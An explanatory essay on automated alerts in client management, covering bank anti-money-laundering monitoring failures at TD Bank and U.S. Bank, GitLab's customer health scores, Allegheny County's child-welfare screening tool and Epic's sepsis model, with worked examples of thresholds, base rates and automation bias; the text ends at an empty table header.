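# Automated monitoring and alerts in client management: how over-reliance on machine-generated flags arises and how oversight can work

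## How client-monitoring systems turn records into alerts

Client management is an organisation's continuing work of looking after, supervising or checking its clients, who may be bank customers, companies that subscribe to a software product, families in contact with social services, patients, or people on parole. Software now does part of this work by comparing each client's records with a condition the organisation has set. When a client meets the condition, the software produces an alert (or flag) so that a person will look. Many organisations also keep a scorecard (or health score), which combines several measures of a client into one number or colour and updates automatically. The threshold is the value at which a score or measurement triggers an alert.

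A monitoring system produces an alert by applying a rule or score and a threshold to client data. The alert then waits in a queue for a reviewer, and the process ends with a decision and some record of the outcome. British financial firms work from guidance by the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), an industry body. JMLSG's *Monitoring customer activity* (2021), the consultation text of one chapter, names three essentials of any monitoring system: it flags activity, the right people review the flags promptly, and somebody acts on what they find. Software can do the flagging, but the review and follow-up depend on staff.

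### An alert at a bank

Banks have to monitor their customers' accounts for signs of money laundering. In the United States, examiners use a manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) to assess this monitoring. According to the manual's chapter on suspicious activity, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, automated systems receive a data feed of deposits, withdrawals, transfers and cash-machine transactions directly from the bank's core processing system.

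The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), which charges the company with causing its bank to neglect this duty, describes software that filters transactions through rules called "scenarios". When a transaction or series of transactions fits a scenario's parameters, the system generates an alert. Analysts then review each alert and, if they decide the activity was suspicious, escalate it or file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

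One filter in the FFIEC manual, for example, flags cash transactions of about $3,000 each that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. Changing any of these three numbers changes which customers are flagged. An analyst reviews the account and whatever the bank knows about the customer, searches outside sources, and writes a recommendation. Another person or a committee typically makes the final decision on whether to file a suspicious activity report.

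An ordinary event such as an inheritance or the sale of a house can trigger an alert. Under the manual, the 30-day deadline for filing a report therefore starts only when a reviewer has concluded that the activity is suspicious, not when the alert appears.

The manual tells banks to document their decisions, including decisions not to file a suspicious activity report. But FinCEN (2025), in answers issued jointly with the banking regulators, stated that no rule requires banks to document a decision not to file, and that a short statement is usually enough for banks that choose to. This saves work, but a bank may then keep little record of why an analyst dismissed an alert, which it would need later to work out which rules waste analysts' time.

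### An alert at a software supplier

GitLab sells a platform on which other companies write and release software, and it publishes much of its internal handbook. It monitors its customers to find those likely to cancel or shrink a subscription. GitLab's *Customer Health Scoring* lists the inputs, which include product usage, support tickets, the date of the last meeting, and the opinion of the customer success manager, the employee who looks after the account. Gainsight, a commercial program, turns these into a score out of 100. A score of 75 or more is green, 50 to 74 is yellow, and anything lower is red.

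The colour of a customer's rating determines who is notified. Under GitLab's *Customer Health Assessment and Management*, a yellow rating goes to the account team, a regional manager and a director, and a red rating also goes to the sales managers and a vice-president. The customer success manager writes weekly updates for a red customer and monthly updates for one not at risk, and can open a formal escalation when the account needs help from other departments. GitLab's *Account Team* page also lists any score other than green as a reason for the team to meet. Once the customer is no longer at risk, the customer success manager records what resolved the problem and resets the rating.

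The manager therefore reviews a score that they partly supplied, whereas a bank analyst normally has no input into the alerts they receive.

### An alert at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the process begins when someone calls to report suspected child abuse or neglect. A call screener must decide whether to send the report for investigation ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). The screener records the allegation, adds other members of the household, checks the names against the county's data warehouse, and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

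In the version that De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the score is a rank rather than a probability. A score of 20 means that the estimate for at least one child on the report is in the top 5 per cent. The software shows no score when the records hold too little information, which happened with 7.5 per cent of reports in the period they studied.

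A report now falls under a "high-risk protocol" if it scores 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, and under a "low-risk protocol" if it scores 12 or less and every child is aged seven or older. In either case, the screener sees the label instead of the number, and the software preselects the matching decision. Supervisors can make a different decision from the one the alert or score recommends (an override), and the county says they regularly do. Investigators never see the score. The county reasons that this prevents the score from affecting their assessment of the family or a later decision to remove a child.

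The tool sorts cases that a person would have looked at anyway, because someone has already reported every family in this queue. A bank's system instead screens millions of customers, most of whom nobody has complained about.

### Types of rule and score

The simplest design is a fixed rule that defines in advance what counts as unusual. A bank can combine several, for example by applying one rule to all retail customers and a stricter one to those whose wages arrive by direct deposit. Rules are easy to explain. The *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity* (2024) from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, notes that a bank can match each rule to a known warning sign, which is harder with machine learning. It also notes that criminals can read the published warning signs that banks work from.

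GitLab's score is a different type, a weighted composite. Each group of measures earns points, and the total is their weighted average. The table applies GitLab's weights to an invented customer. This customer uses the product heavily and has a half-finished plan for its goals. Its manager logged a good opinion 80 days ago, and nobody has met with the customer since.

| Group of measures | Weight | Points | Adds to total | Weight if usage data is missing | Adds to total |
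|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product usage | 50% | 90 | 45 | none | 0 |
| Manager's opinion | 25% | 100 | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| Outcomes | 10% | 50 | 5 | 20% | 10 |
| Support | 5% | 100 | 5 | 10% | 10 |
| Engagement | 10% | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Total | | | 80 (green) | | 70 (yellow) |

GitLab rates the customer green because its heavy usage outweighs its silence. If the usage feed stops, GitLab blanks the usage measures after 60 days and spreads their weight proportionally over the remaining measures. The customer then turns yellow, although its conduct has not changed. The manager's opinion now carries half the weight and supplies 50 of the customer's 70 points. GitLab marks that opinion as stale after 90 days and deletes it after 120.

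GitLab protects against averaging by turning a customer's whole score red when the manager rates the customer red, regardless of the other measures. A manager's green rating doesn't override them. GitLab's *Customer Success Management Handbook* encourages managers to use the red rating quickly, for any potential risk.

Missing data can also have the opposite effect. Allison Pickens, a vice-president at Gainsight, described a scorecard for support problems that defaults to green if no alert exists. A manager looking at a green card cannot tell a contented customer from one whose trouble fits none of the alert's conditions. I think a blank like GitLab's is less misleading, in any design, than a colour that stands for no information.

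Predictive models get their weights from past cases rather than from a committee. Allegheny County's developers used nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014 and 800 items of administrative data to find which items best predicted what happened to the children afterwards. The first version predicted both removal from the home and a further report to the hotline. The county later stopped predicting further reports, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse. Banks train models in the same way on their old suspicious activity reports, sometimes to replace the rules and sometimes as a "booster" on top of them, and Wolfsberg Group (2025) finds that its industry is increasingly adopting such methods as they become cheaper. GitLab uses both a composite score and a model that predicts which customers will leave or cut back, but warns in its handbook that prediction is "not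 a silver bullet".

The remaining design compares a client's activity with that client's own past. A customer who has paid in $500 a month for years and suddenly pays in $9,000 stands out even if no fixed rule covers the amount. The Justice Department calls such changes a standard indicator of suspicious activity, and faults TD Bank for having no scenario that looked for them. But this comparison can miss activity that has been unusual from the start. The FFIEC manual describes a cheque-cashing shop that deposits large sums of cash, when a business of that kind would normally withdraw cash to pay its customers. The shop's deposits look steady against its own past, and only a comparison with similar businesses exposes them. Many systems therefore make both comparisons.

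None of these designs detects the problem directly. JMLSG says that the systems on the market detect only unusual behaviour, which may, after analysis, lead to a suspicion of money laundering. The hotline score is also indirect. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the county's 2024 account says that the model predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal in that time. Because removal depends on officials, a harmed child whom nobody noticed would count as a good outcome in the training data.

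### What the systems replaced, and why organisations buy them

Client-monitoring systems have mostly left older methods in place. Banks still review customers' files at intervals and take referrals from staff, and JMLSG says that intuition, face-to-face contact and the ability, gained through experience, to recognise what makes no sense for a particular customer "cannot be automated". GitLab's managers hold regular calls with their customers and at least one business review a year. Complaints still come in, as support tickets that feed the score or telephone calls that start a hotline case. But staff now often turn first to the clients the software has picked out.

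The most obvious reason to automate monitoring is the number of customers. TD Bank had over 10 million customers in the United States, and prosecutors treat automated monitoring as necessary for a bank of that size. GitLab wants to score more than 95 per cent of its customers, including a tier it calls "Tech Touch", for which it collects neither managers' opinions nor meeting data. If GitLab's rule for missing measures applies in full to these customers, product usage makes up about 91 per cent of their scores.

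Allegheny County stresses consistency. Before 2016, its screeners had access to the same records but didn't have time to read them all, and different screeners decided similar cases differently. The county says they screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. Those figures appear to rely on the model's own risk ranking. If so, they show that the screeners disagreed with the model, but they show that the screeners were wrong only if the model's ranking is accurate.

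The time saved is less certain. The county says its tool spares staff a long search through records. Its research review cites work in Colorado by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, who estimated that a screening algorithm cut the processing time per report by about 5 per cent, a useful but small saving.

There is little independent evidence that commercial health scores have any benefit. GitLab's handbook page lists testing the score against past results and finding it effective among its criteria for success, but gives no results. Vendors advertise accuracy figures, but these are sellers' claims about their own products and are not a sound basis for judging how well the scores work.

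### Terms for errors and for trust

Suppose a supplier has 1,000 customers, 50 of whom will cancel this year. Its system flags 100 customers, including 30 of those 50.

- **Base rate** is the share of all clients who have the problem: 50 of the supplier's 1,000 customers will cancel, or 5 per cent.
- A **false alert** is an alert on a client who does not have the problem: the supplier's managers will ring 70 customers who never meant to leave.
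- A **missed case** is a client who has the problem but triggers no alert: 20 customers will cancel without a warning.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of clients with the problem whom the system flags: it caught 30 of the 50 who will cancel, or 60 per cent. Data scientists, and the Wolfsberg Group, call this recall.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are correct: 30 of the 100 flagged customers will cancel, or 30 per cent.

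An organisation can estimate precision from its reviewers' decisions if it records them. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate because a missed case produces no alert to review. The Wolfsberg Group suggests that banks review suspicious activity reports that began with a staff referral and ask why the software did not find those customers.

**Automation bias** is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking other available information, as when a probation officer accepts a "low risk" label without opening the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into two kinds of error. In an **omission error**, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an account manager hears a customer complain about a failed project but does nothing because the dashboard is green. In a **commission error**, a person acts wrongly because the system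 gave an alert, as when a bank closes a shopkeeper's account after a flag even though the file already contained an innocent explanation for the deposits.

**Compliance** means responding to an alert, such as when a nurse visits a patient because the monitor flagged a change. **Reliance** means assuming that all is well when there is no alert, such as when the nurse leaves unflagged patients until tomorrow. Both save time when the system is good, and whether they do harm depends on how often the alert, or its absence, is wrong.

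## How an alert threshold trades missed problems against false alerts

Lowering an alert threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alerts, and raising it does the opposite. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen, explains why. Suppose software gives every client a risk score. Clients with a real problem tend to score higher than those without one, but the two groups overlap. A shopkeeper banking the takings from a street festival can get the same score as a careful money launderer, so any threshold low enough to catch the launderer also flags the shopkeeper.

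Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, which draws on 63 interviews, describes the same choice in banking. A bank can search for a criminal pattern with a few broad criteria and pick up a lot of innocent activity, or use very detailed criteria and miss much of what it wants to find.

A small change in an alert threshold has the most effect on missed problems and false alerts when many cases lie near the threshold. US banks must generally report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a FinCEN analysis which found that doubling both amounts would have reduced cash reports by 65 per cent in 2018, but suspicious activity reports by only 21 per cent. These thresholds govern reports to the government rather than alerts, but changing an alert threshold works the same way.

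### Why only better information reduces both errors

Signal detection theory separates the position of the threshold from the quality of the score, which it measures by the distance between the average scores of healthy clients and clients with a problem. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 2.4 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 5 per cent of healthy clients (its false-positive rate) then catches about 77 per cent of clients with a problem, while a stricter threshold that flags 1 per cent of healthy clients catches about 53 per cent. The organisation can set the threshold anywhere, but reducing one kind of error increases the other.

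New information can move the groups further apart. If the distance grew from 2.4 to 3 standard deviations, the organisation could catch 80 per cent of the problems while flagging about 1.5 per cent of healthy clients. It would miss fewer problems and raise fewer false alerts than with the 5 per cent threshold above.

Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, measured such a gain on about half a million transfers that had triggered alerts at an undisclosed bank. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which sells software of this kind. Their first model scored each account on its own payment history. At a threshold that flagged 20 per cent of the accounts with no suspicious activity report, it caught close to 80 per cent of the accounts that had one. The team then added data on how many other parties each account and its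 neighbours dealt with. With the threshold still set to flag 20 per cent of the accounts without a report, the share of reported accounts that the model caught rose by 11.6 percentage points.

Data on links to accounts already under suspicion added 13.4 points, but only in an idealised test in which investigators' verdicts arrived immediately. When the verdicts arrived a week late, the gain was at most 6.4 points. Every account in this experiment had already triggered a rule, so the results apply to sorting alerts and don't measure how many launderers the rules missed.

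### How the base rate limits precision

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe how well a system separates the two groups. Precision depends as well on how common the problem is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Take 10,000 clients, of whom 100 have a real problem. The table compares two thresholds.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
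|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 50 |
| False alerts | 495 | 99 |
| All alerts | 575 | 149 |
| Precision | 14% | 34% |
| Missed cases | 20 | 50 |

Most alerts are false at either threshold because the healthy group is 99 times larger, so even a small share of it outnumbers the real cases.

Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one adds 426 alerts, of which 30 (7 per cent) are correct. That is half the share for all alerts at the looser threshold. The organisation gets about 13 more false alerts for each extra problem it finds.

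Precision is much lower when the problem is rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 clients had the problem, the looser threshold would produce 8 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. Precision would fall below 2 per cent, even though the software would be just as good at telling clients with the problem from those without it.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Whether 13 false alerts are a fair price for one more problem found depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a client has the problem, C_false the cost of a false alert, and C_miss the cost of a missed case. Flagging the client has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because the alert is wasted only if the client is healthy. Leaving the client alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

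(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Solving for p gives the rule: flag the client when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply this rule to alerts about attacks on computer networks. They assume that a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alert, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9 per cent. An alert at that threshold is worth raising even though it is ten times as likely to be false as true. In their simulation, combining this threshold with corrected probabilities cut the total harm from errors by orders of magnitude compared with stricter thresholds. But no analyst took part, and they used the same assumed ratio of harms to set the threshold and score the results, so the comparison favoured their method.

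The rule works only if p is a true probability. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, among the clients it puts at 9 per cent, about 9 in 100 have the problem. GitLab's health score and Allegheny County's rank from 1 to 20 are not probabilities, so neither organisation could apply the rule without first measuring how often clients at each score had the problem. The rule also assumes that a correct alert prevents all the harm a missed problem would cause. If reviewers recognise only half the real problems that reach them, or can do nothing about half of them, a correct alert is worth half as much and the threshold should be higher.

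In banking, the outcome to predict is uncertain. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) defines an alarm as a case where the estimated probability that the bank should report a transaction reaches a threshold. A model can learn this probability from a bank's records more easily than it can learn whether anyone laundered money, but its scores also reflect the bank's past reporting habits.

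The best threshold also depends on whether the organisation counts harm to others as well as to itself. Baer (2017), testifying to the US Congress for the banking industry, said that compliance officers had "powerful incentives to trigger as many alerts" as possible. He argued that reports protect a bank if a customer later turns out to be a criminal, while nobody measures whether the reports help the police. For such a bank, C_miss includes the regulator's anger, and C_false may leave out the trouble an unfounded alert causes the customer.

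### Setting the threshold by staff time

An organisation can instead work out how many alerts its staff have time to review and take that many from the top of the ranking. For example, in one trial at the bank that *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes, capacity planners used a model's risk score to decide which alerts came first.

Good figures for how long an alert takes to review are scarce. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, a blog post from a software vendor, cites an industry benchmark of 30 to 45 minutes for a first review. At that pace, first reviews in the example would take 288 to 431 hours with the looser threshold and 75 to 112 hours with the stricter one.

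Banks' figures make the vendor's range plausible. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), an association of large US banks, surveyed 15 of its members and estimated that they spend 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report they file. FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours leaves out the review of alerts, as Banking Exchange explains in *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. An earlier Bank Policy Institute survey, *Getting to Effectiveness*, implies about 25 alerts for each report. At that rate, 21.41 hours per report is roughly 50 minutes per alert, including the time spent writing reports. However, both the vendor and the banks have an interest in making the burden look heavy.

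The next table compares the cost rule with a limit on staff time. It assumes the same 10,000 clients (100 with a problem), bell curves 2.4 standard deviations apart, and 30 to 45 minutes per alert.

| How the organisation sets the threshold | Probability of a problem at the threshold | Alerts | Problems found | Problems missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By cost, if a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alert | 2% | 763 | 82 | 18 | 382–572 |
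| By cost, if a miss costs 10 times as much | 9% | 214 | 60 | 40 | 107–160 |
| By staff time, with room for 100 reviews | 20% | 100 | 45 | 55 | 50–75 |

A team with time for 100 reviews ignores every client whose chance of a problem is below 20 per cent. Under the cost rule, that cutoff is right only if a miss costs four times as much as a false alert. The team's staffing level therefore implies that ratio, though the team may never have considered it.

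The two methods also respond differently when problems become more common. If 200 clients had the problem instead of 100, the cost rule at ten to one would raise the number of alerts from 214 to about 450, and missed cases would rise from 40 to about 59. The team with 100 reviews would still do only 100. Its precision would improve to about 72 per cent, so a manager who watched only precision would think the system was getting better, even though missed cases had risen from 55 to about 128.

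From at least 2009 until July 2014, U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, configured its monitoring software to generate a set number of alerts each month, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). It also capped alerts from the six of its 22 rules that generated the most. For much of this time the bank had 25 to 30 investigators, and an employee noted that the number of alerts they worked depended increasingly on staffing alone. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found alerts on over 57,000 customers, some of them possibly counted twice, of whom the bank had reviewed fewer than 100. In its agreement with the US Department of Justice, the bank's parent company accepted that staffing levels and resources had determined the caps.

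The bank had evidence that the caps were causing it to miss reportable transactions. When its staff sampled transactions just below the alert threshold, about half led to a suspicious activity report in the year to November 2011. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, gives a range from 25 to as much as 80 per cent for such samples. A bank that ignores transactions with an even chance of being reportable is treating a needless review as at least as bad as a missed report.

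Reviewing the highest-ranked clients first is a sensible use of limited staff time. U.S. Bank went wrong by basing how much risk it examined on the size of its staff, and by keeping both the caps and the staffing largely unchanged when its own samples showed what it was missing.

### How rules accumulate

Many systems apply a large number of rules and flag a client who meets any of them. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* passes its transactions through 70 to 100 rules. Each rule can look accurate by itself even when the whole set flags a large share of healthy clients.

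Suppose each of 20 rules wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy clients, and the rules are independent, so that triggering one makes a client no more likely to trigger another. The probability that a healthy client triggers none of them is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The other 18 per cent of healthy clients, about 1,800 people in the example of 10,000 clients, trigger at least one alert. Even if the rules caught all 100 real problems, only about 5 per cent of the flagged clients would have one. To bring the combined false-positive rate down to 1 per cent, the organisation would have to tighten each rule until it flagged only 0.05 per cent of healthy clients, and each rule would then miss more real problems.

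In practice, rules are seldom independent. The sale of a house can trigger both a rule about large deposits and a rule about departures from the client's past behaviour. If the same 99 healthy clients met all 20 rules, the combined rate would be 1 per cent. If the rules formed four independent groups of five, and the rules within each group always fired together, it would be 3.9 per cent. The rate is highest, at 20 per cent, when no healthy client meets more than one rule.

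Correlation between the rules changes how many different healthy clients they flag, but the total number of false alerts stays at about 1,980 in all these cases. Overlapping rules therefore save reviewers' time only if the organisation groups alerts by client. A rule that largely repeats another also finds few new problems.

False alerts can also accumulate over time. A monthly check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy clients would flag about 11 per cent of them at least once in a year if each month's result were independent. Busy accounts might also attract more false alerts, because each transaction is another chance to trigger one. *TRACK* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering in payment networks, tested this by adding ordinary activity to innocent accounts while keeping the model and threshold fixed. Models that picked out the most telling transactions kept a low false-positive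 rate that did not rise steadily as activity grew, while those that averaged all of an account's transactions gave less stable scores.

### The claim that 95 per cent of bank alerts are false

Writers on bank monitoring often say that 90 to 95 per cent of alerts, or even more, are false. Columbia SIPA's web page *Detecting Financial Crimes* gives that range, and a 2026 article in the trade publication Biometric Update is headlined *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem*.

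Such figures mostly trace back to the industry, and none of those cited here is an official count. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* takes its "over 90%" from an earlier review. Jensen and Iosifidis write that over 98 per cent of alarms can be false, citing a 2019 article by the consultancy McKinsey. Eddin and colleagues take their range of 95 to 98 per cent from Lannoo and Parlour's *Anti-Money Laundering in the EU* (2021), a think-tank report of a task force's discussions. Redhead's table of estimates draws on four consultancies, and its oldest source is a PwC paper from September 2010. A few months earlier, ACAMS's *The Effectiveness of Transaction Monitoring* (2010), a survey by an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, found that less than 10 per cent of alerts typically led to an investigation.

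False positive rates do not all measure the same thing. In the industry, the term usually means the share of alerts that are false, whereas in signal detection theory it means the share of healthy clients who are flagged. The looser threshold in the example has a false positive rate of 86 per cent by the industry's definition and 5 per cent by the theory's.

Definitions of a true alert also vary. Sudan, an executive at a software vendor, writes in *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* that 5 per cent of alerts are true and that only 40 per cent of those result in a report. On these figures, 95 per cent of alerts are false if an alert counts as true once it passes the first review, and 98 per cent are false if it must lead to a report.

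Under either definition, the figure records reviewers' decisions. Redhead defines the industry's rate as the proportion of alerts that investigators consider neither unusual nor suspicious. According to PwC (2019), banks usually treat an alert they do not find suspicious as a false positive and do no further work on it, so nobody learns whether the reviewer was right. One of Redhead's interviewees contrasted this with fraud, where the customer rings the bank to complain, whereas "launderers don't leave a calling card". In a 2020 notice quoted in Money Laundering News' *Federal Register Notice Implicates Debate Over BSA Reporting Burden*, FinCEN said it would need more information on how hard it is to determine whether alerts are true. A filed report does not prove laundering either, especially if banks file defensively, as Baer claims.

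Counts of how many alerts lead to a report are more reliable than the repeated estimates. In Eddin and colleagues' data, fewer than 3 per cent of alerted accounts were involved in a reported transaction. The Bank Policy Institute's 19 participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 reports per 100 alerts. This rate is rough because some reports start with a staff referral and one report can cover several alerts. The closest thing to an official figure comes from the U.S. Bank case. When the bank re-examined six months of activity without its old limits, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about 9 per 100.

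The share of alerts that lead to a report also varies widely within banking. Redhead cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which 0.2 per cent of alerts led to a report in capital markets, 1 per cent in wealth management, 5 per cent in corporate banking and 14 per cent in retail banking. His interviewees estimated that 50 to 60 per cent of alerts raised by front-office staff led to a report, because staff apply common sense before they refer a customer.

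Well over 90 per cent of automated alerts at the large banks in these counts led to no report, but it is not known how many of those alerts concerned innocent customers. Even proof that 95 per cent of a bank's alerts were false would not show that its threshold was too low, because an alert with a 5 per cent chance of being right is worth reviewing if missing a problem does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alert. To judge the threshold, a bank needs to know how often the alerts closest to it are right, which can differ from the average over all alerts.

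## How serious problems pass without an alert

A badly placed threshold is only one reason a client with a serious problem may trigger no alert. The software may never receive the relevant records, or its rule may require a condition that can never occur. It may measure a stand-in for the problem, or average one bad sign with several good ones. A system can start to miss problems it once caught because clients and products have changed since anyone last adjusted it.

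Most of these causes came together at TD Bank, where three money-laundering networks moved about $670 million through customer accounts. The fullest account is the US Department of Justice's charging document. It gives the prosecutors' version of events, but the bank and its holding company pleaded guilty in October 2024. In a parallel settlement, FinCEN fined the bank $1.3 billion, and the bank admitted that it had wilfully failed to run an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. In its *Consent Order* (2024), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the bank, found "systemic breakdowns" in the bank's monitoring. The bank neither admitted nor denied that finding.

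### Activity the software never receives

TD Bank's software could not flag most customer transactions because the bank never sent it the records. According to the US Department of Justice, the bank left out most cheques, transfers between accounts at the bank, and all domestic automated clearing house payments, the electronic transfers that carry wages and bills in the United States. From January 2018 to April 2024, its monitoring missed 92 per cent of transactions by number and 74 per cent by value, a total of more than 14.6 billion transactions worth over $18.3 trillion.

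The amount of crime within the gap is smaller than this sum, since many of the transactions were low-risk. FinCEN put the suspicious transactions that the bank failed to report at about $1.5 billion. The true figure may be higher, and the settlement requires a consultant to search the bank's old transactions for others it should have reported.

A gap this large can make the system's other results misleading. If suspicious activity were equally common in every type of transaction, software that caught 80 per cent of the suspicious transactions it received would have caught only about 6 per cent of all those at the bank.

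Staff knew about the gap. In 2012 the bank raised its risk rating for clearing-house payments to "medium", largely because it did not monitor them. Employees proposed rules to cover these payments, but an executive rejected the proposal. Another employee raised the matter in 2019 and 2020, without success.

A record can also enter a bank's systems without the detail needed to detect a problem. Da Ying Sze, known to staff as David, laundered about $470 million through TD Bank, mostly by depositing cash into accounts in other people's names. When banks report a large cash deposit, they must name the person who hands over the cash. TD Bank's form came pre-filled with the account holder's name, and employees regularly added no other. Some of them had accepted gift cards from Sze. As a result, 564 reports covering more than $412 million failed to identify him, and a search of those reports for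 one person paying into many accounts would have found almost no trace of him.

Hospital monitoring has a similar gap. Epic Systems' patient-record software, which many US hospitals use, includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model's second version at four US health systems. That version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless blood count results have arrived. Between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, began before a reliable score was available, and the study's accuracy figures exclude them. The researchers set the threshold to catch 60 per cent of the remaining cases. If the excluded cases are counted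 as missed, the share caught falls to 42 per cent at the University of Michigan and 54 per cent at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

### Rules that cannot fire

Sometimes the software receives the records but applies a rule that they can almost never trigger. In 2017 TD Bank began offering Zelle, an app for payments between individuals. According to the US Department of Justice, three years later the bank added Zelle payments to two rules it had written for wire transfers. Those rules flagged a personal customer who deposited more than $10,000 or transferred more than $9,000 within five days. But personal customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in any 30-day period.

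Prosecutors conclude that the rules covered activity that "effectively could not occur". On these figures, however, a customer could have exceeded the $9,000 threshold by sending nearly a full month's allowance within five days. Anyone who sent smaller sums through Zelle, as launderers typically do, would not have triggered an alert on those payments alone. Comparing the thresholds with the app's limit would have revealed the problem without anyone reviewing payments.

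In July 2021 the bank's executives told the OCC that they had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. The statement was accurate, but the monitoring rules could catch almost nothing. Later that year the bank shelved a project to write suitable rules because Zelle was not "an exposed risk or regulatory need". The bank's customers moved more than $75 billion through Zelle during the period the charges cover.

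The bank had also switched off rules that could have raised alerts. In about 2011 it retired several rules on large cash transactions by businesses, intending to test them, reset their thresholds and bring them back. They stayed off until late 2022. In March 2021 a network posing as a jewellery wholesaler opened accounts at the bank, and it later deposited more than $122 million in cash in one of them without triggering any automated alerts on that account. Prosecutors calculate that one of the retired rules would have produced about 161 alerts on the account over 13 months, and another 271 on business accounts that David's network controlled.

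The jewellery network then moved about $120 million from that account to its other accounts at the bank. Money that leaves an account soon after it arrives is a common sign of laundering. The bank had rules to detect this, but they did not cover transfers between accounts at the bank.

The 161 missing alerts would have given TD Bank's analysts many chances to look at the account, but the bank might still not have stopped the network. Regulators had already fined it in 2013 over a fraud in which its software generated numerous alerts, yet the bank failed to report about $900 million of suspicious activity on time.

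### Proxies that miss the problem

A score can work as designed and still miss the problem if its developers trained it to predict something else. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had this weakness. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the developers identified past cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently. They also dated each case from the moment a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to identify patients whose sepsis clinicians had already recognized.

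It also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat a patient could raise the patient's score. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* calls this incorporation bias, meaning that an input that helps predict the outcome also helps define it. In a related problem the paper describes, doctors order some tests only once they suspect an illness, so the existence of a test result suggests that the patient is ill, whatever the result shows. A model that uses such signals looks accurate on old records but gives little warning on a ward.

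Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured how much this version missed. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

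The model flagged 6,971 of the stays, or 18 per cent. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33 per cent, and missed the other 1,709. Of the stays it flagged, 12 per cent involved sepsis. The researchers also measured how often a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scored higher than one without it. Chance would give 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the researchers found 63 per cent.

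Epic replied that the study had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, an Epic representative also called the threshold relatively low and said a higher one would suit doctors and nurses better because it would produce fewer false alerts. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed.

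Later work supports the explanation that the model had learned from clinicians' suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, cites figures showing that the model's score fell from 87 per cent to 63 per cent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The commentary describes these figures as the share of high-risk patients identified, but they appear to come from the ranking measure above, on which 53 per cent is barely better than chance.

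Allegheny County's hotline score and bank models trained on past suspicious activity reports can have the same weakness.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which corrected some of these faults and let each hospital adjust the model to its own patients. The table compares the main evaluations.

| Evaluation | Version and setting | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
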